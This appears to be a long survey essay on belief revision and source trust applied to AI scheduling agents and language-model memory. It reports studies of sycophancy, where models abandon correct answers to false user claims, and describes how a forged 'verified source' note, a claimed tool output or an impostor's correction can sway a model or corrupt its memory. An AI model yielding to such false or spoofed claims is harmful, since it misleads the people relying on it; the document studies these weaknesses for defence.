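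Partitions also make expertise symmetric, so a source trusted to say that p is true is equally trusted to say that p is false. Hunter and Booth (2023), in *Joint Trust for Belief Revision*, give a counterexample from a zoo, where one keeper watched a sick animal yesterday and another is watching it today. The manager should believe today's keeper if they say that the animal has eaten since yesterday morning, but not if they say that it hasn't, because it may have eaten yesterday. Similarly, a colleague who has checked one of a company's two booking systems can establish that a room is booked but not that it is free.

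Hunter and Booth therefore replace the partition with a list of sentences on which the agent trusts the source. The agent revises by the strongest sentence on the list that follows from the report. Hunter and Booth also want the manager to believe the two keepers when they say together that the animal has not eaten. Their definition doesn't produce this result, because under it the agent trusts a group only on sentences on which it trusts at least one member. They acknowledge that the definition doesn't capture some intuitions about groups.

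### Manipulability

Suppose the agent trusts the organizer about the day but not about the room, and the organizer wants it to believe that the room is free. The agent won't accept "The room is not booked", but it will accept "It is not on Monday" and conclude from this that the room is free. Booth and Hunter call a revision operation manipulable if a source can sometimes make the agent believe p by reporting something else, when reporting p would fail. Under such an operation, a source may benefit from misreporting.

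Their example is a lamp that is bright with two good batteries, dim with one and dark with none. You supplied one battery and believe that it works. A rival supplied the other, tests the lamp in private, and can tell bright, dim and dark apart. You should believe the rival who says "My battery is dead", but not one who says "My battery works", since that rival may have seen a dim light and blamed your battery. You would also believe "Both batteries work", so a rival who wants you to trust their battery does best to say that.

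Booth and Hunter consider manipulability neither surprising nor undesirable, because trusting someone on a subject includes accepting what follows from their claims. They also prove that a source cannot gain by being vaguer. If the agent would not believe p when told p, it will not come to believe p when told "p or q". This limits manipulation, but a source can still lie effectively about a subject on which the agent trusts it. Before releasing the room, the scheduling agent should notice that nobody who knows about rooms has told it the room is free.

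### Learning who is an expert

Booth and Hunter take the partition as given. Singleton and Booth (2022), in *Who's the Expert?*, let the agent form beliefs about expertise as well as about the facts. In their model, a possible world specifies the facts in several cases, such as different patients or different weeks' meetings. It also specifies a partition for each source, which stays the same across cases. They assume sources are honest and make false reports only when they go beyond their expertise. One source is always right, and the agent can treat its own observations as reports from that source.

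This lets the agent settle the disagreement between Ana and Ben. Ana says this week's meeting is not on Monday and Ben says it is, so they cannot both be experts on what day the meeting is. The agent then learns from the call log that last week's meeting was on Monday, although Ana had said it would not be, so it now knows that Ana is not an expert on this. If it presumes that people are experts unless it has reason to think otherwise, as it would under several of Singleton and Booth's operators, it believes Ben about this week.

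A single report that the agent knows is false disqualifies Ana permanently, which is too harsh because she may have mistyped. In this model, the agent's knowledge comes from the reliable source, what it knew at the start, and the assumption that reports are true as far as their source's expertise goes. If the agent only believed that the meeting was on Monday, that would not show that Ana lacks expertise.

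*Trust Graphs for Belief Revision* (Hunter and Tadey, 2022) makes the learning gradual. The agent gives each pair of worlds a score for how strongly it trusts the source to tell them apart. Every score starts at the number of reports in the source's record. A true report adds 1 to the score of each pair in which it is true in one world and false in the other, and a false report subtracts 1. Suppose a user has been right twice about the day and wrong once about the room. Every score starts at 3. The final scores are 5 for worlds that differ only in the day, 2 for worlds that differ only in the room, and 4 for worlds that differ in both. If the agent ignores distinctions that score 3 or less, it arrives at the organizer's partition. The method assumes somebody has already marked each past report as true or false.

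### Revising trust and belief together

*Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* (2025) treats what to trust and what to believe as separate questions, and leaves open how an agent should change what it trusts. In *On the Joint Revision of Belief and Trust*, Yasser and Ismail argue that revising beliefs and revising trust are inseparable. Their agent stores how strongly it holds each belief, how much it trusts each source on each topic, and a history of who said what.

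Suppose Ben tells the agent that the meeting is on Monday and that Cleo is chairing. The organizer, whom the agent trusts more, then says the meeting is not on Monday. The agent drops its belief about the day and may trust Ben less. It may then also stop believing that Cleo is chairing, although the organizer said nothing about that. Under the usual principle of changing beliefs as little as possible, this further loss would be irrational. Yasser and Ismail allow it because both beliefs came from Ben, and they note that each change in trust can lead to more changes in belief, possibly for many rounds.

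The framework's postulates limit when trust may change but, with good reason, do not specify exactly how. In one example, Jordan makes two claims, and a more trusted source then confirms one and refutes the other. Jordan might deserve more trust or less, depending on how the agent weighs the two. A later version of the framework, *Trust Is All You Need* (2021), adds a class of operators and a representation theorem for them.

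Two of Yasser and Ismail's limits matter for corrections. A source can gain trust from its own report only if the agent has evidence for the report that does not depend on that source, so users cannot build up their credibility by agreeing with themselves. But a source can lose trust without independent evidence against its report. The agent's beliefs only need to imply that the rejected report is false, and the belief that the user tried to correct is enough for this.

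### How many reports it takes

Degrees of belief and trust can also be probabilities. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the meeting is on Monday, and a colleague who is right 90% of the time says that it is not. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the colleague is right this time is:

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.009 / 0.108 ≈ 0.08

In 1,000 situations like this, the meeting would be on Monday in 990, and colleagues of this kind would wrongly deny that in 99 of them. The meeting would be on another day in the other 10, and they would correctly deny that it was on Monday in 9 of those. So only 9 of the 108 denials would be true.

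The odds of "not Monday" against "Monday" start at 1 to 99, and each independent report multiplies them by 0.9/0.1 = 9. In *Revising Beliefs on the Basis of Evidence*, Delgrande uses a threshold to turn probabilities into beliefs. The agent collects the most probable worlds until their total probability reaches the threshold, and believes whatever is true in all of them. The last column of the table uses a threshold of 0.9 and leaves out the room.

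| Independent reports | Odds of "not Monday" | Probability of "not Monday" | What the agent believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 99 | 0.01 | Monday |
| 1 | 9 : 99 | 0.08 | Monday |
| 2 | 81 : 99 | 0.45 | No opinion |
| 3 | 729 : 99 | 0.88 | No opinion |
| 4 | 6,561 : 99 | 0.99 | Not Monday |

A single report would make the correction more likely than not only if its source were right more than 99% of the time. This threshold seldom justifies ignoring people, because few beliefs about meetings deserve a probability of 0.99. If the agent had been only 80% sure that the meeting was on Monday, one report from the same colleague would have raised the probability of "not Monday" from 0.20 to 0.69.

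The table assumes that errors in the reports are independent. If one colleague writes the same thing three times without checking again, the later messages would have arrived whether or not the claim was true, so the probability stays at 0.08. If the colleague checks the calendar again before repeating the claim, and would catch a mistake half the time, a repetition is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. It therefore doubles the odds and raises the probability to 0.15, whereas a report from a second, independent colleague would raise it to 0.45. Under Singleton and Booth's duplicate removal postulate, repeating a report about the same case changes nothing. The operators in their model that rank worlds in advance satisfy this postulate, but some that add up a score for each report do not.

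### Which postulates fail

Delgrande compares this kind of updating with the AGM postulates, for sources that are right more than half the time but not always. Closure, Extensionality and Consistency hold. The Success postulate can fail after one report but holds after enough of them, provided the agent initially gave the claim a nonzero probability. This result assumes independent observations, so it does not show that a user who keeps repeating a claim will eventually convince the agent.

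Inclusion, Vacuity and both supplementary postulates can fail too. Delgrande's counterexample to Inclusion, adapted to the calendar, has an agent that believes the meeting is on Monday but has no opinion about whether the room is booked. Its threshold for belief is 0.97, and it gives a probability of 0.96 to the meeting being on Monday with the room booked. Somebody who is right 80% of the time then confirms that the meeting is on Monday. This raises that probability to about 0.975, so the agent starts to believe that the room is booked, although nobody mentioned the room.

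In the counterexample to Vacuity, the agent loses a belief. Its threshold for belief is 0.9, it gives a probability of 0.92 to the meeting being on Monday, and it has no opinion about whether the room is booked. A report that the room is booked is consistent with its beliefs. But the report is slightly more likely if the meeting is on another day, so the probability of Monday falls to 0.89 and the agent stops believing that the meeting is on Monday.

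Delgrande can restore Inclusion by having the agent keep every world that it considered possible and that fits the report. The failure of Vacuity seems unavoidable. Only C3 of the Darwiche–Pearl postulates is sure to hold, mainly because the threshold hides differences in probability among the worlds that fit the agent's beliefs. The corresponding conditions hold for the probabilities themselves. If reports are close enough to certain, the result is lexicographic revision and all the AGM postulates hold again.

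### How distrust can protect an error

So far the colleague's reliability was fixed at 90%, but in practice an agent has to estimate it. A correction that the agent finds improbable is also evidence that its source is unreliable. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.8 chance that a user is right 90% of the time, and a 0.2 chance that the user is guessing and right half the time. The user's overall reliability is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor, 2026) models partial trust as a similar mixture of the reliability a source claims and an alternative. If the user denies that the meeting is on Monday, the probability that the correction is true rises only to 0.04, and the probability that the user is reliable falls from 0.80 to 0.46.

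This is fine if the agent's confidence in Monday is justified, but it causes problems if the agent is wrong and uses its own beliefs to judge the user's accuracy. Suppose a user has been right in nine reports out of ten and then corrects the dates of eight different meetings. All eight corrections are true, because a faulty import gave the agent the wrong dates. The agent is 99% sure of each date, so it refuses each correction and records it as the user's mistake. The user's record falls from 9 out of 10 to 9 out of 18, or 50%, so the agent treats the next correction as no evidence either way. After the agent refuses that one too, the record drops below 50%, and the agent will treat the user's denial of a date as evidence that the date is right.

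The agent now rejects corrections from the person best placed to fix its errors. Yasser and Ismail's postulates permit this because they let the disputed belief count against the user's credibility. People similarly tend to trust sources more when the sources' conclusions match what they already believe, according to *When Truth Misleads* (2026). Research summarized in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* also finds that people generalize incompetence more broadly than expertise. An agent that did the same would trust the user less about names and rooms after rejecting their corrections about dates.

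Estimating the facts and the user's reliability together does not help enough. Suppose the earlier agent, which starts with a 0.8 probability that the user is reliable, weighs all eight corrections at once. If it gives each date an independent 1% chance of being wrong, it finds a guessing user far more likely than eight unrelated errors, and its probability that the user is reliable drops to about 1 in 50,000.

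Now suppose the agent instead allows a 1% chance that the import failed and made every date wrong, and otherwise takes every date to be right. It is exactly as sure of each date as before. But it now has two main explanations to compare:

- The import failed and the user is reliable: 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.00344
- The import worked and the user is guessing: 0.99 × 0.2 × 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.00077

The agent concludes that the import failed, with a probability of about 0.82. It reaches the opposite conclusion from the same corrections because it allowed for a common cause of its own errors. An agent therefore needs to treat the origin of its beliefs as another source that could be unreliable. Singleton and Booth's model does this if the import is an ordinary source. When the user contradicts the import, the agent learns only that they cannot both be experts on dates.

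### Evidence that breaks the circle

To judge the user fairly, the agent needs evidence that doesn't depend on the disputed belief. The best evidence is usually a record of what happened, such as the call log, which shows whether anybody met on Monday regardless of what the agent and the user believed. Hunter and Tadey's scores become useful if the agent uses such records to determine which reports were true. If the agent that lowered its trust to 0.46 finds that the meeting was not on Monday, the probability that the user is reliable rises to 0.88, above where it started. That probability falls to 0.44 if the meeting was on Monday.

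The agent can gather some evidence about the user's credibility before anybody checks the claim. It can find out whether the user organized the meeting, has permission to edit the calendar entry, or is writing from an unfamiliar device. None of this evidence depends on whether the agent likes what the user said. Other people can also provide evidence if their information comes from neither the user nor the import. A colleague who confirms the date after reading it in the agent's own reminder adds no evidence.

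These examples suggest a stricter version of Yasser and Ismail's rule, in which the agent needs independent evidence to lower its trust in a source, not only to raise it. As a Bayesian could point out, an improbable claim is evidence about the speaker, but only to the extent that the agent was right to find the claim improbable, which is what the user disputes. Under the stricter rule, a careless user keeps the agent's trust until somebody checks, which seems acceptable when checking means opening a calendar. In the meantime, the agent can still refuse a correction it gives a probability of 0.08. It should keep the report in case a second person says the same, and should not count the refusal as a mistake by the user.

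## How language-model agents handle corrections

The scheduling agent ranks four worlds, so its beliefs are always clear. An agent built on a language model, a program trained to continue text, has no such written ranking. Its "beliefs" could be any of three things, and the postulates apply differently to each.

| Where the belief is | What a user's correction changes | What the postulates constrain |
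|---|---|---|
| An answer the model gives | The conversation the model reads before it answers again | Its answers before and after the correction |
| An entry in an external memory | The notes the agent will read in later conversations | A finite set of sentences, much like a belief base |
| A disposition in the model's weights, the numbers set by training | Nothing, unless somebody retrains or edits the model | Every answer the model would give in any conversation |

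An agent can record a correction and still fail to use it. For example, it may save a note that a meeting is on Wednesday but later answer "Monday" because it found an older note first.

### When a reason goes and the conclusion should stay

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tests whether models can give up a reason while keeping a conclusion that other reasons still support. In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. The model chooses B, then the user withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. B is still the right choice because it has the highest score. In the matching cases, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

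The ten models were open-weight (anyone can download them) and had 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their first choice was right every time. After the withdrawal, they were right in 93.1% of the cases where the answer should change, but in only 46.7% of the cases where it should stay the same.

The withdrawal calls for contraction. The agent should drop "B has priority", add nothing, and work out the choice from what remains. A model that treats the withdrawal as "not B" is revising by the negation of its own answer. It will pick the better of A and C, which is right only when the answer should change. Qwen3-14B came close to this pattern, scoring 100% when the answer should change and 17.1% when it should stay. Llama-3.1-8B did not, scoring 96.8% and 91.1%. The mistake appears in some of the models' written reasoning, which leaves out the candidate whose priority the user withdrew and compares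 the other two. Confusing contraction with revision may not explain every error. A model could also switch because a repeated question often means the first answer was wrong.

Park and colleagues repeated the test on three existing sets of reasoning problems. The second figure in each cell below is for models that wrote brief reasoning before answering.

| Task | Correct before withdrawal | Correct after, answer should stay | Correct after, answer should change |
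|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0% | 46.7%, 74.5% | 93.1%, 91.8% |
| bAbI (keeping track of changing situations) | 76.1% | 64.5%, 79.8% | 56.4%, 80.1% |
| FOLIO (logical inference) | 63.1% | 30.9%, 53.5% | 81.3%, 80.9% |
| ProofWriter (logical inference) | 52.7% | 28.6%, 41.2% | 42.3%, 58.4% |

Reasoning helped most in cases where the answer should stay the same, but it did not close the gap on three of the four tasks. Instructions helped less. Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy in those cases by an average of 3.2 percentage points. On the candidate task, this instruction raised accuracy by 8.6 points, but a general request to be accurate raised it by 7.0, so most of the improvement probably did not come from the advice about evidence.

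Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task, worked far better. Qwen3-14B's score on candidates who should stay chosen rose from 17.1% to 99.8%. But training on the candidate task raised the corresponding scores on the other three tasks by only 2 to 6 points on average, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 10.8 points on FOLIO. A model that had learned contraction as a general operation should have improved more on the other tasks.

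Suppose a scheduling agent with this fault has read an invitation for Monday, and the organizer has separately confirmed the day. If a user says, "Ignore that invitation, it was only a draft", the agent may discard Monday as the date even though the organizer's confirmation still supports it.

### Stale notes and what depends on them

The opposite mistake is to keep a conclusion after its last support is gone. This is easy to do when an agent stores notes for months, because people rarely say that an old note is now wrong. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios in which a later observation invalidates an earlier memory without explicitly denying it, and asked 1,200 questions about them. They found that an agent can recognize a memory is outdated and still not use the new information. Models also tended to accept questions that assumed the old information was still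 true, such as "Which room are we in on Monday?" when the meeting has moved. They had particular trouble when a change to one memory should have changed others.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, concentrate on that last problem. In their example, an agent notes that a user is free on Friday afternoon, concludes that a 3 p.m. review is feasible, and is about to schedule it. The user then mentions a flight on Friday afternoon, which contradicts the first note, but doesn't mention the review. An agent whose memory corrects only the contradicted note can still book the review.

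The StateGraph system records which notes depend on which. The idea goes back to Doyle's truth maintenance systems, but those systems were given the reasons for each belief, while StateGraph has to infer them from conversations. It first collects pairs of notes that might be connected. For each pair, it asks a language model whether the second note would still hold if the first were no longer valid and everything else stayed the same. If the answer is no, the dependence is strict. When a note later becomes invalid, StateGraph withdraws a strictly dependent note only if that note has no remaining independent support. It marks notes with a weaker dependence as uncertain.

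Wang and colleagues tested this on StateChangeBench, a set of 50 cases they wrote. The scores below combine the share of a system's withdrawn notes that had lost their support with the share of unsupported notes it found. A perfect score is 100.

| System | One step from the change | Two steps | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| StateGraph | 82.7 | 79.3 | 75.1 |
| CUPMem, the memory system from *STALE* | 75.8 | 62.9 | 49.1 |
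| Model given the full history | 72.5 | 57.8 | 42.6 |
| Mem0, another memory system | 65.1 | 47.2 | 30.8 |

When Wang and colleagues made StateGraph mark every dependent note it reached as stale, the share of notes it wrongly withdrew rose from 5.2% to 25.0%. When they removed only the check for whether a note had other support, the share rose to 21.0%. These wrong withdrawals are similar to dropping candidate B along with B's priority.

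The evidence is thin. Each column rests on 10 to 15 cases, Wang and colleagues no longer know how many times they ran each system, and one language model both judges the dependencies and checks for other support. StateGraph's search for possible connections found only 62.5% of the real ones. StateGraph answered 52.0% of the STALE questions correctly and CUPMem 51.7%, so most of StateGraph's advantage disappears there. StateGraph did much better at working out the current state in STALE, scoring 75.4%, which fits the finding that a system can recognize a change without using it.

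Part of the difficulty is that dependence is hard to define. The human annotators agreed well on which notes were still valid, but only moderately on what type of dependence connected them. Parikh's relevance axiom had the same problem, because somebody had to decide whether the room booking and the day were separate subjects.

### Kumiho, a memory designed around the postulates

In *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, Young Bin Park (2026) described Kumiho, a memory system whose operations are meant to satisfy the basic AGM postulates. Eight months later, Tzitzikas, Ntarmos and colleagues (2026) wrote in a joint statement, *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management*, that belief revision offers starting points for agent memory which have "not yet been connected to LLM agents". Because of Kumiho, that was no longer quite true.

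Kumiho keeps an item for each subject, such as a user's favorite color, and a series of entries under it. Entries never change. A movable tag marks the current one, and the agent's belief base consists of whatever the tagged entries contain. A correction takes three steps:

1. Kumiho writes a new entry with the corrected content.
2. It links the new entry to the old one with an edge labeled "Supersedes".
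3. It moves the tag to the new entry.

The old entry stays in storage, where a person can inspect it, but is no longer part of the belief base. The revision satisfies the success postulate because the new entry contains the input and the tag points to it.

Young Bin Park also offers proofs of Inclusion, Vacuity, Consistency and Extensionality in forms suited to belief bases, and of Relevance and core-retainment, two contraction postulates that limit what an agent may give up. Kumiho passed all 49 scenarios in an automated suite that tests these seven postulates. The scenarios include ten rapid revisions of one item, items named "color" and "colour", and chains of dependent entries.

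The memory system deliberately violates Recovery. Suppose one entry records the day, the room and who is chairing. Contracting by the day removes the tag from the whole entry, and adding the day back creates a new entry that contains only the day, so the room and the chair do not return. If the contraction was a mistake, an operator can restore everything by moving the tag back to the old entry. This seems better than Recovery because a person decides whether to restore the old beliefs.

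Whether Kumiho satisfies the two supplementary postulates is still an open question. It would need something like an entrenchment ordering to establish them, and Park doubts that one criterion would suit every belief. Recency may be right for preferences, the amount of evidence for facts, and a confidence score for inferences. So there is not yet a proof that Kumiho avoids responses like those of the erratic agent.

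Even the basic guarantees are weaker than they sound, because the logic behind the proofs treats all stored sentences as independent. In Park's main example, a user who preferred warm colors says they now prefer cool ones. The two preferences do not contradict each other in that logic, so Vacuity requires the belief base to keep both. Kumiho drops the old one because both are stored under the same item. This is sensible, but strictly it violates Vacuity. If the agent had filed the new preference under a different item, both would have stayed current.

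Core-retainment has a similar problem. The postulate requires that a lost belief helped to imply the one being removed, but when Kumiho loses the room along with the day, the room had not helped to imply the day. The two only shared an entry, which counts as a sufficient connection in the proof. Storing one belief per entry, which Kumiho allows, would fix this. The same choice separated the base {m, b} from the base {m ∧ b}.

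The language model also has to use the right entry. In one recorded case, a user's favorite color was blue, and two days later the user said it was now black. A later search for "favorite color" returned both entries and ranked blue first, with a score of 4.70 against 3.27. The agent's prompt includes an instruction to prefer the newer entry when two conflict. So the belief base satisfies Success by construction, but the answer satisfies it only if the model follows that instruction.

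### A false correction in memory

Suppose an impostor writes "It is not on Monday" and the agent passes this to Kumiho. The false sentence becomes the current entry, and the true one loses its tag. Kumiho can store links from an entry to its evidence, but its definition of revision doesn't use them, so a correction from the impostor has the same effect as one from the organizer. As in AGM, the guarantee covers any input that reaches the operation, so the agent has to do the vetting.

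Kumiho does make the damage easier to repair. The old entry is kept word for word, the links show where the new one came from, and the system can list the entries that depend on it. AGM guarantees none of this. But someone has to notice the mistake first, and until then the agent will send people to the meeting on the wrong day.

The instruction to prefer the newer entry causes errors of its own. Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, distinguish a new state that replaces an old one, a user's correction of an error, and statements that only seem to conflict because they hold in different contexts. They warn against applying a single newest-wins rule to all three. Kumiho uses the same superseding link whether the old entry was false or only out of date, so its history records what the agent believed on a past date but not whether that belief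 was true at the time.

Tzitzikas and colleagues suggest that an agent accept an update to its memory only if its stored facts would remain consistent with an ontology, a fixed description of the kinds of things in a field and the rules they obey. This amounts to credibility-limited revision with the ontology as the core, so it would reject a meeting on 30 February but wouldn't stop the impostor. They acknowledge that a consistent memory can still be wrong, and they also want the agent to record each item's source and time.

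### Yielding to a user who is wrong

Most experiments on false corrections examine a model's answers rather than its stored notes. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with a user's mistaken belief, and they often test this by challenging a correct answer. A model that never changes its answer would pass such a test, but it would also reject every true correction.

In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) measured how often models abandon right answers and how often they repair wrong ones when a user objects. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions, and the user replied to every answer, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could then write a reply before giving its final answer. When the reply was limited to 96 tokens (word fragments), Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and repaired 12.3% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy on general-knowledge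 and academic questions fell by 1.3 points. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and repaired 43.2%, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The user gave no reason in either case, and the higher limit mainly let the model find its own mistakes.

If a is the share of challenged answers that were right, k the share of right answers the model abandons, and c the share of wrong answers it repairs, the change in accuracy is

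(1 − a)c − ak

so challenges help when a is below c/(c + k). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this limit is about 76%, and 66% of its first answers were right. If the same model had started at 90% and nothing else had changed, the challenges would have cost it about 8 points. Real users do not challenge answers at random, however. If they are right to object half the time, a is 50% and the same model gains nearly 15 points. A model's designers therefore need to know how often its users' objections are justified before they decide how readily it should yield.

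*Not One Belief* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for short factual questions, where empty challenges made models abandon correct answers but did not make them fix wrong ones. The two results may be compatible, because a model can rework a multiple-choice problem, but more reasoning may not help it recall a name.

When a user is wrong, a model can also become uncertain without adopting the user's answer. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) separates answers that shift to the user's mistaken belief from those that shift only to uncertainty, which correspond to revision and contraction respectively. In all three models it tested, reasoning made shifts from a correct answer to uncertainty less common.

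Attempts to remove sycophancy from a model also tend to make it correct fewer of its wrong answers. Lee altered the internal activity of Qwen3-4B, which reduced the share of right answers it abandoned from 6.1% to zero but also reduced the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning, and Lee found signs that the two tendencies separate when it can write a full reply.

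Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found a similar trade-off in much stronger models. They added to each question a claim that contradicted the model's answer. Half the claims were false, and half corrected a mistake. They attributed each claim either to the user or to a source they described as trustworthy, such as an expert, a textbook or a tool.

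| Model | Adopted the claim from a user | Adopted it from a trustworthy source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks far better than Sonnet 5 on a test of sycophancy, but it also rejected most claims from the trustworthy sources. A model should accept claims more often from better sources, yet the difference in acceptance rates is only 6 points for Opus 5 and 20 for Sonnet 5. Instructions not to defer to the user lowered both rates, even though they mentioned only the user.

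Shapira and colleagues tested whether models yield to users' false claims to please them. They told the models in one condition that only an independent grader would see the answer, and the false claims had about the same effect as before. This suggests that the models treat a user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight. In the terms used for reports, the models behave as if a false message would be more surprising than it is.

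### Weighing the source

Language models respond to what they are told about a source. In *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), endorsements of an answer influenced models more when the endorser was more expert, from medical students up to board-certified physicians, whether the answer was right or wrong. Models that reason before answering were about as susceptible as the others. Wrong endorsements from experts also made models more confident in the error.

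*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tested prompts that stated how often the source of a suggestion was right, instead of giving the source a title. A Gemma model followed a wrong suggestion 1.3% of the time when the source's stated accuracy was 20%, 8.8% when it was 50%, and 58.6% when it was 90%. The corresponding rates for a Claude model were 2.6%, 2.1% and 20.3%, while GPT-5.4's rate hardly changed.

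These figures alone don't show whether a model yields too often or too rarely, because how readily it should yield depends on its own confidence as well as the source's reliability. According to the study, judging Gemma's 58.6% would require knowing how confident Gemma was on each question.

Anyone can type a claim that a source is reliable, though. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) added to trivia questions a note that began "According to the verified source" and gave a wrong answer. Seven of eight models, all but Gemini-3.1-Pro, abandoned between 45% and 88% of the answers they had previously got right. In most of the models, the same wrong answer had less effect when it came from a user who claimed to be an expert. Shapira and colleagues found that a user's claim that a lookup tool had returned an answer influenced most models nearly as much as the tool's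 own output.

An agent that takes corrections has a serious weakness if it relies on a message's text to judge who sent it. An impostor who writes "The booking system confirms that it is not on Monday" may gain much of the booking system's credibility. Booth and Hunter's partitions help only if the agent knows who is speaking, so the software that delivers a message would have to identify the sender in a way the sender can't forge.

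Trust in sources and deference to users seem to be partly separate inside the models. Kumar and Chopra identified a pattern of internal activity associated with each. Removing the source pattern from Qwen3.5 lowered agreement with wrong sources by 69.6 points and with wrong users by 16.8. Removing the user pattern lowered agreement with wrong sources by 10.8 points and with wrong users by 41.6. Shapira and colleagues emphasize the overlap, because disabling weights that support sycophancy also made open models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. Either way, a model trained not to defer to users may still defer to a false "verified" note, so developers need to test deference to both users and sources.

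An agent can also judge a source correctly and then ignore that judgment. According to *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, a benchmark called Learn2Discern separates this error from misjudging the source. The distinction matters when fixing an agent, because a better record of which sources have been right won't help an agent that doesn't use it.

### Are there beliefs to revise?

A skeptic can object that language models lack the stable beliefs that the theory assumes. AGM describes an agent with one belief set and a definite response to each input. Lee gave OLMo-2 7B the same questions and the same challenge under two conditions. The model never changed its answer when it had to answer at once, but it abandoned 19.7% of its right answers when it could write a full reply. It also opened 80% of its full replies with a concession to the user, often without changing the answer. It is unclear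 which of these responses expresses what the model believes.

Language models' answers also vary with the wording of a question, which violates Extensionality. If two equivalent corrections produce different results, no plausibility ordering can generate both, so the representation theorem doesn't apply and the agent may have no hidden ordering.

Earlier research on editing single facts in a model's weights met the same difficulty. In 2024, Hase and colleagues treated such editing as a form of belief revision. Wang and colleagues cite tests from 2023 and 2024 in which models recalled an edited fact but failed to reason from it. If the edited fact counts as a belief, the model holds it without believing its consequences, so the model's beliefs are not closed under consequence.

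One reply is that the postulates work well as tests of behavior. They specify what an agent should answer after a correction, and a tester can check this without deciding whether the agent has beliefs. Levi's reading of K as a set of commitments supports this reply, because an agent that books rooms and sends reminders can be held to what it has said. Testing a model is easier than testing a person, since the tester can restart the same conversation and try a different correction each time.

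| Rule | A test for a calendar agent |
|---|---|
| Extensionality | Give the same correction in two equivalent wordings. The later answers should match. |
| Relative success | Give a correction the agent may refuse. If it refuses, none of its other answers should change. |
| C2 | Say "It is not on Monday", then "Sorry, it is Monday". The answers should match those of a copy that heard only the second message. |
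| Contraction | Withdraw one of two independent reasons for Monday. The agent should still answer "Monday". |

The last test is essentially the one Park and colleagues ran, and its result is informative whether or not one thinks machines have beliefs. Because a model's answers can vary from run to run, a tester should compare how often each answer occurs over many runs.

A tester who scored models on Success alone would give the highest score to a model that accepts every correction, even false ones. C2 is disputed, and an agent may fail it only because it has concluded that the user is careless. Lee's models appeared to do better or worse depending on how long a reply they could write, so a model that passes a test with short replies should be retested with the tools, memory and reply length it will have in use.

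## Disbelieving a correction and still complying with it

People who correct an agent usually also want it to do something. Suppose the user writes, "It is not on Monday. Cancel the room," but the scheduling agent has good evidence for Monday and gives the correction a probability of only 0.08. The agent can still cancel the room, because the message contains three inputs and it doubts only one of them.

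| Input | What could be wrong with it | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| A claim about the world: the meeting is not on Monday | It could be false | Weigh it as evidence |
| A claim about wishes: the user wants the booking cancelled | The user could have misspoken | Normally believe it |
| An instruction: cancel the room | The user could lack the right to give it | Check that right, then normally comply |

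An instruction is neither true nor false, so the Success postulate does not apply to it.

After cancelling, the agent should believe that the meeting is on Monday and has no room booked. It reaches this belief by update, because its own action changed the world. Believing the correction could have made the agent less useful. With its original ranks, revising by "not Monday" leads it to conclude that the room is not booked, so it might have replied that there was nothing to cancel.

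The agent should not pretend to agree. It can write, "I've cancelled the room. The invitation still says Monday, so the meeting now has no room."

### Authority about one's own wishes

Why should the agent believe the user about the wish but not about the day? The argument runs:

1. People know what they want better than anyone else does.
2. What they say matches what they want.
3. They still want it when the agent acts.
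4. They would still want it if they knew what the agent knows.
5. So the agent should act on what they say they want.

Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, describes the popular view that an agent who learns an expert's degree of belief about a matter within their expertise should adopt it. People usually know their own wishes best, so each user can be considered an expert on them. A user may still be wrong, for example by insisting on 8 a.m. meetings and then regretting every one. But to know better than the user, the agent would need a good record of that user's regrets, which it seldom has.

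When a user makes a slip, such as typing "Monday" when they mean Tuesday's room, the message is poor evidence of what they want. The user still knows what they want, so the agent should read the instruction back instead of substituting its own guess.

When a user changes their mind, the agent's beliefs about what the user wants call for update. If the user asks on Tuesday to cancel the room and on Wednesday wants it back, both messages were true when the user sent them. Recency counts for more here than it does with facts about meetings, because Wednesday's message describes a later state of mind and the user is the best witness to it. An exception is a user who says, "Don't let me cancel the room, whatever I tell you on Friday." This user has asked in advance for a later wish to be overruled, and a rule that the newest instruction wins would defeat the purpose of that request.

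Uninformed wishes are the hardest case, because an agent that doubts the user about the day has reason to suspect that the user's wish is uninformed. A user who wants to cancel the room only because they think the meeting is on another day would probably withdraw the instruction after seeing the invitation. But the user may want to cancel because everybody is joining from home, in which case the day doesn't matter. The instruction "Cancel the room" fits both explanations. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a related result that if every action that is best for one goal is also best for another, even a perfectly rational person's choice cannot make an assistant certain of the first goal.

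So the agent should mention the invitation before it cancels, at least if another team might take the room within minutes. If the user has seen the invitation and still wants to cancel, the agent should cancel, whatever it believes about the day.

### How uncertainty supports deference

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a reason for an agent to let people overrule it. The robot's goal in the paper is to benefit a human, but it is uncertain what would do so. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

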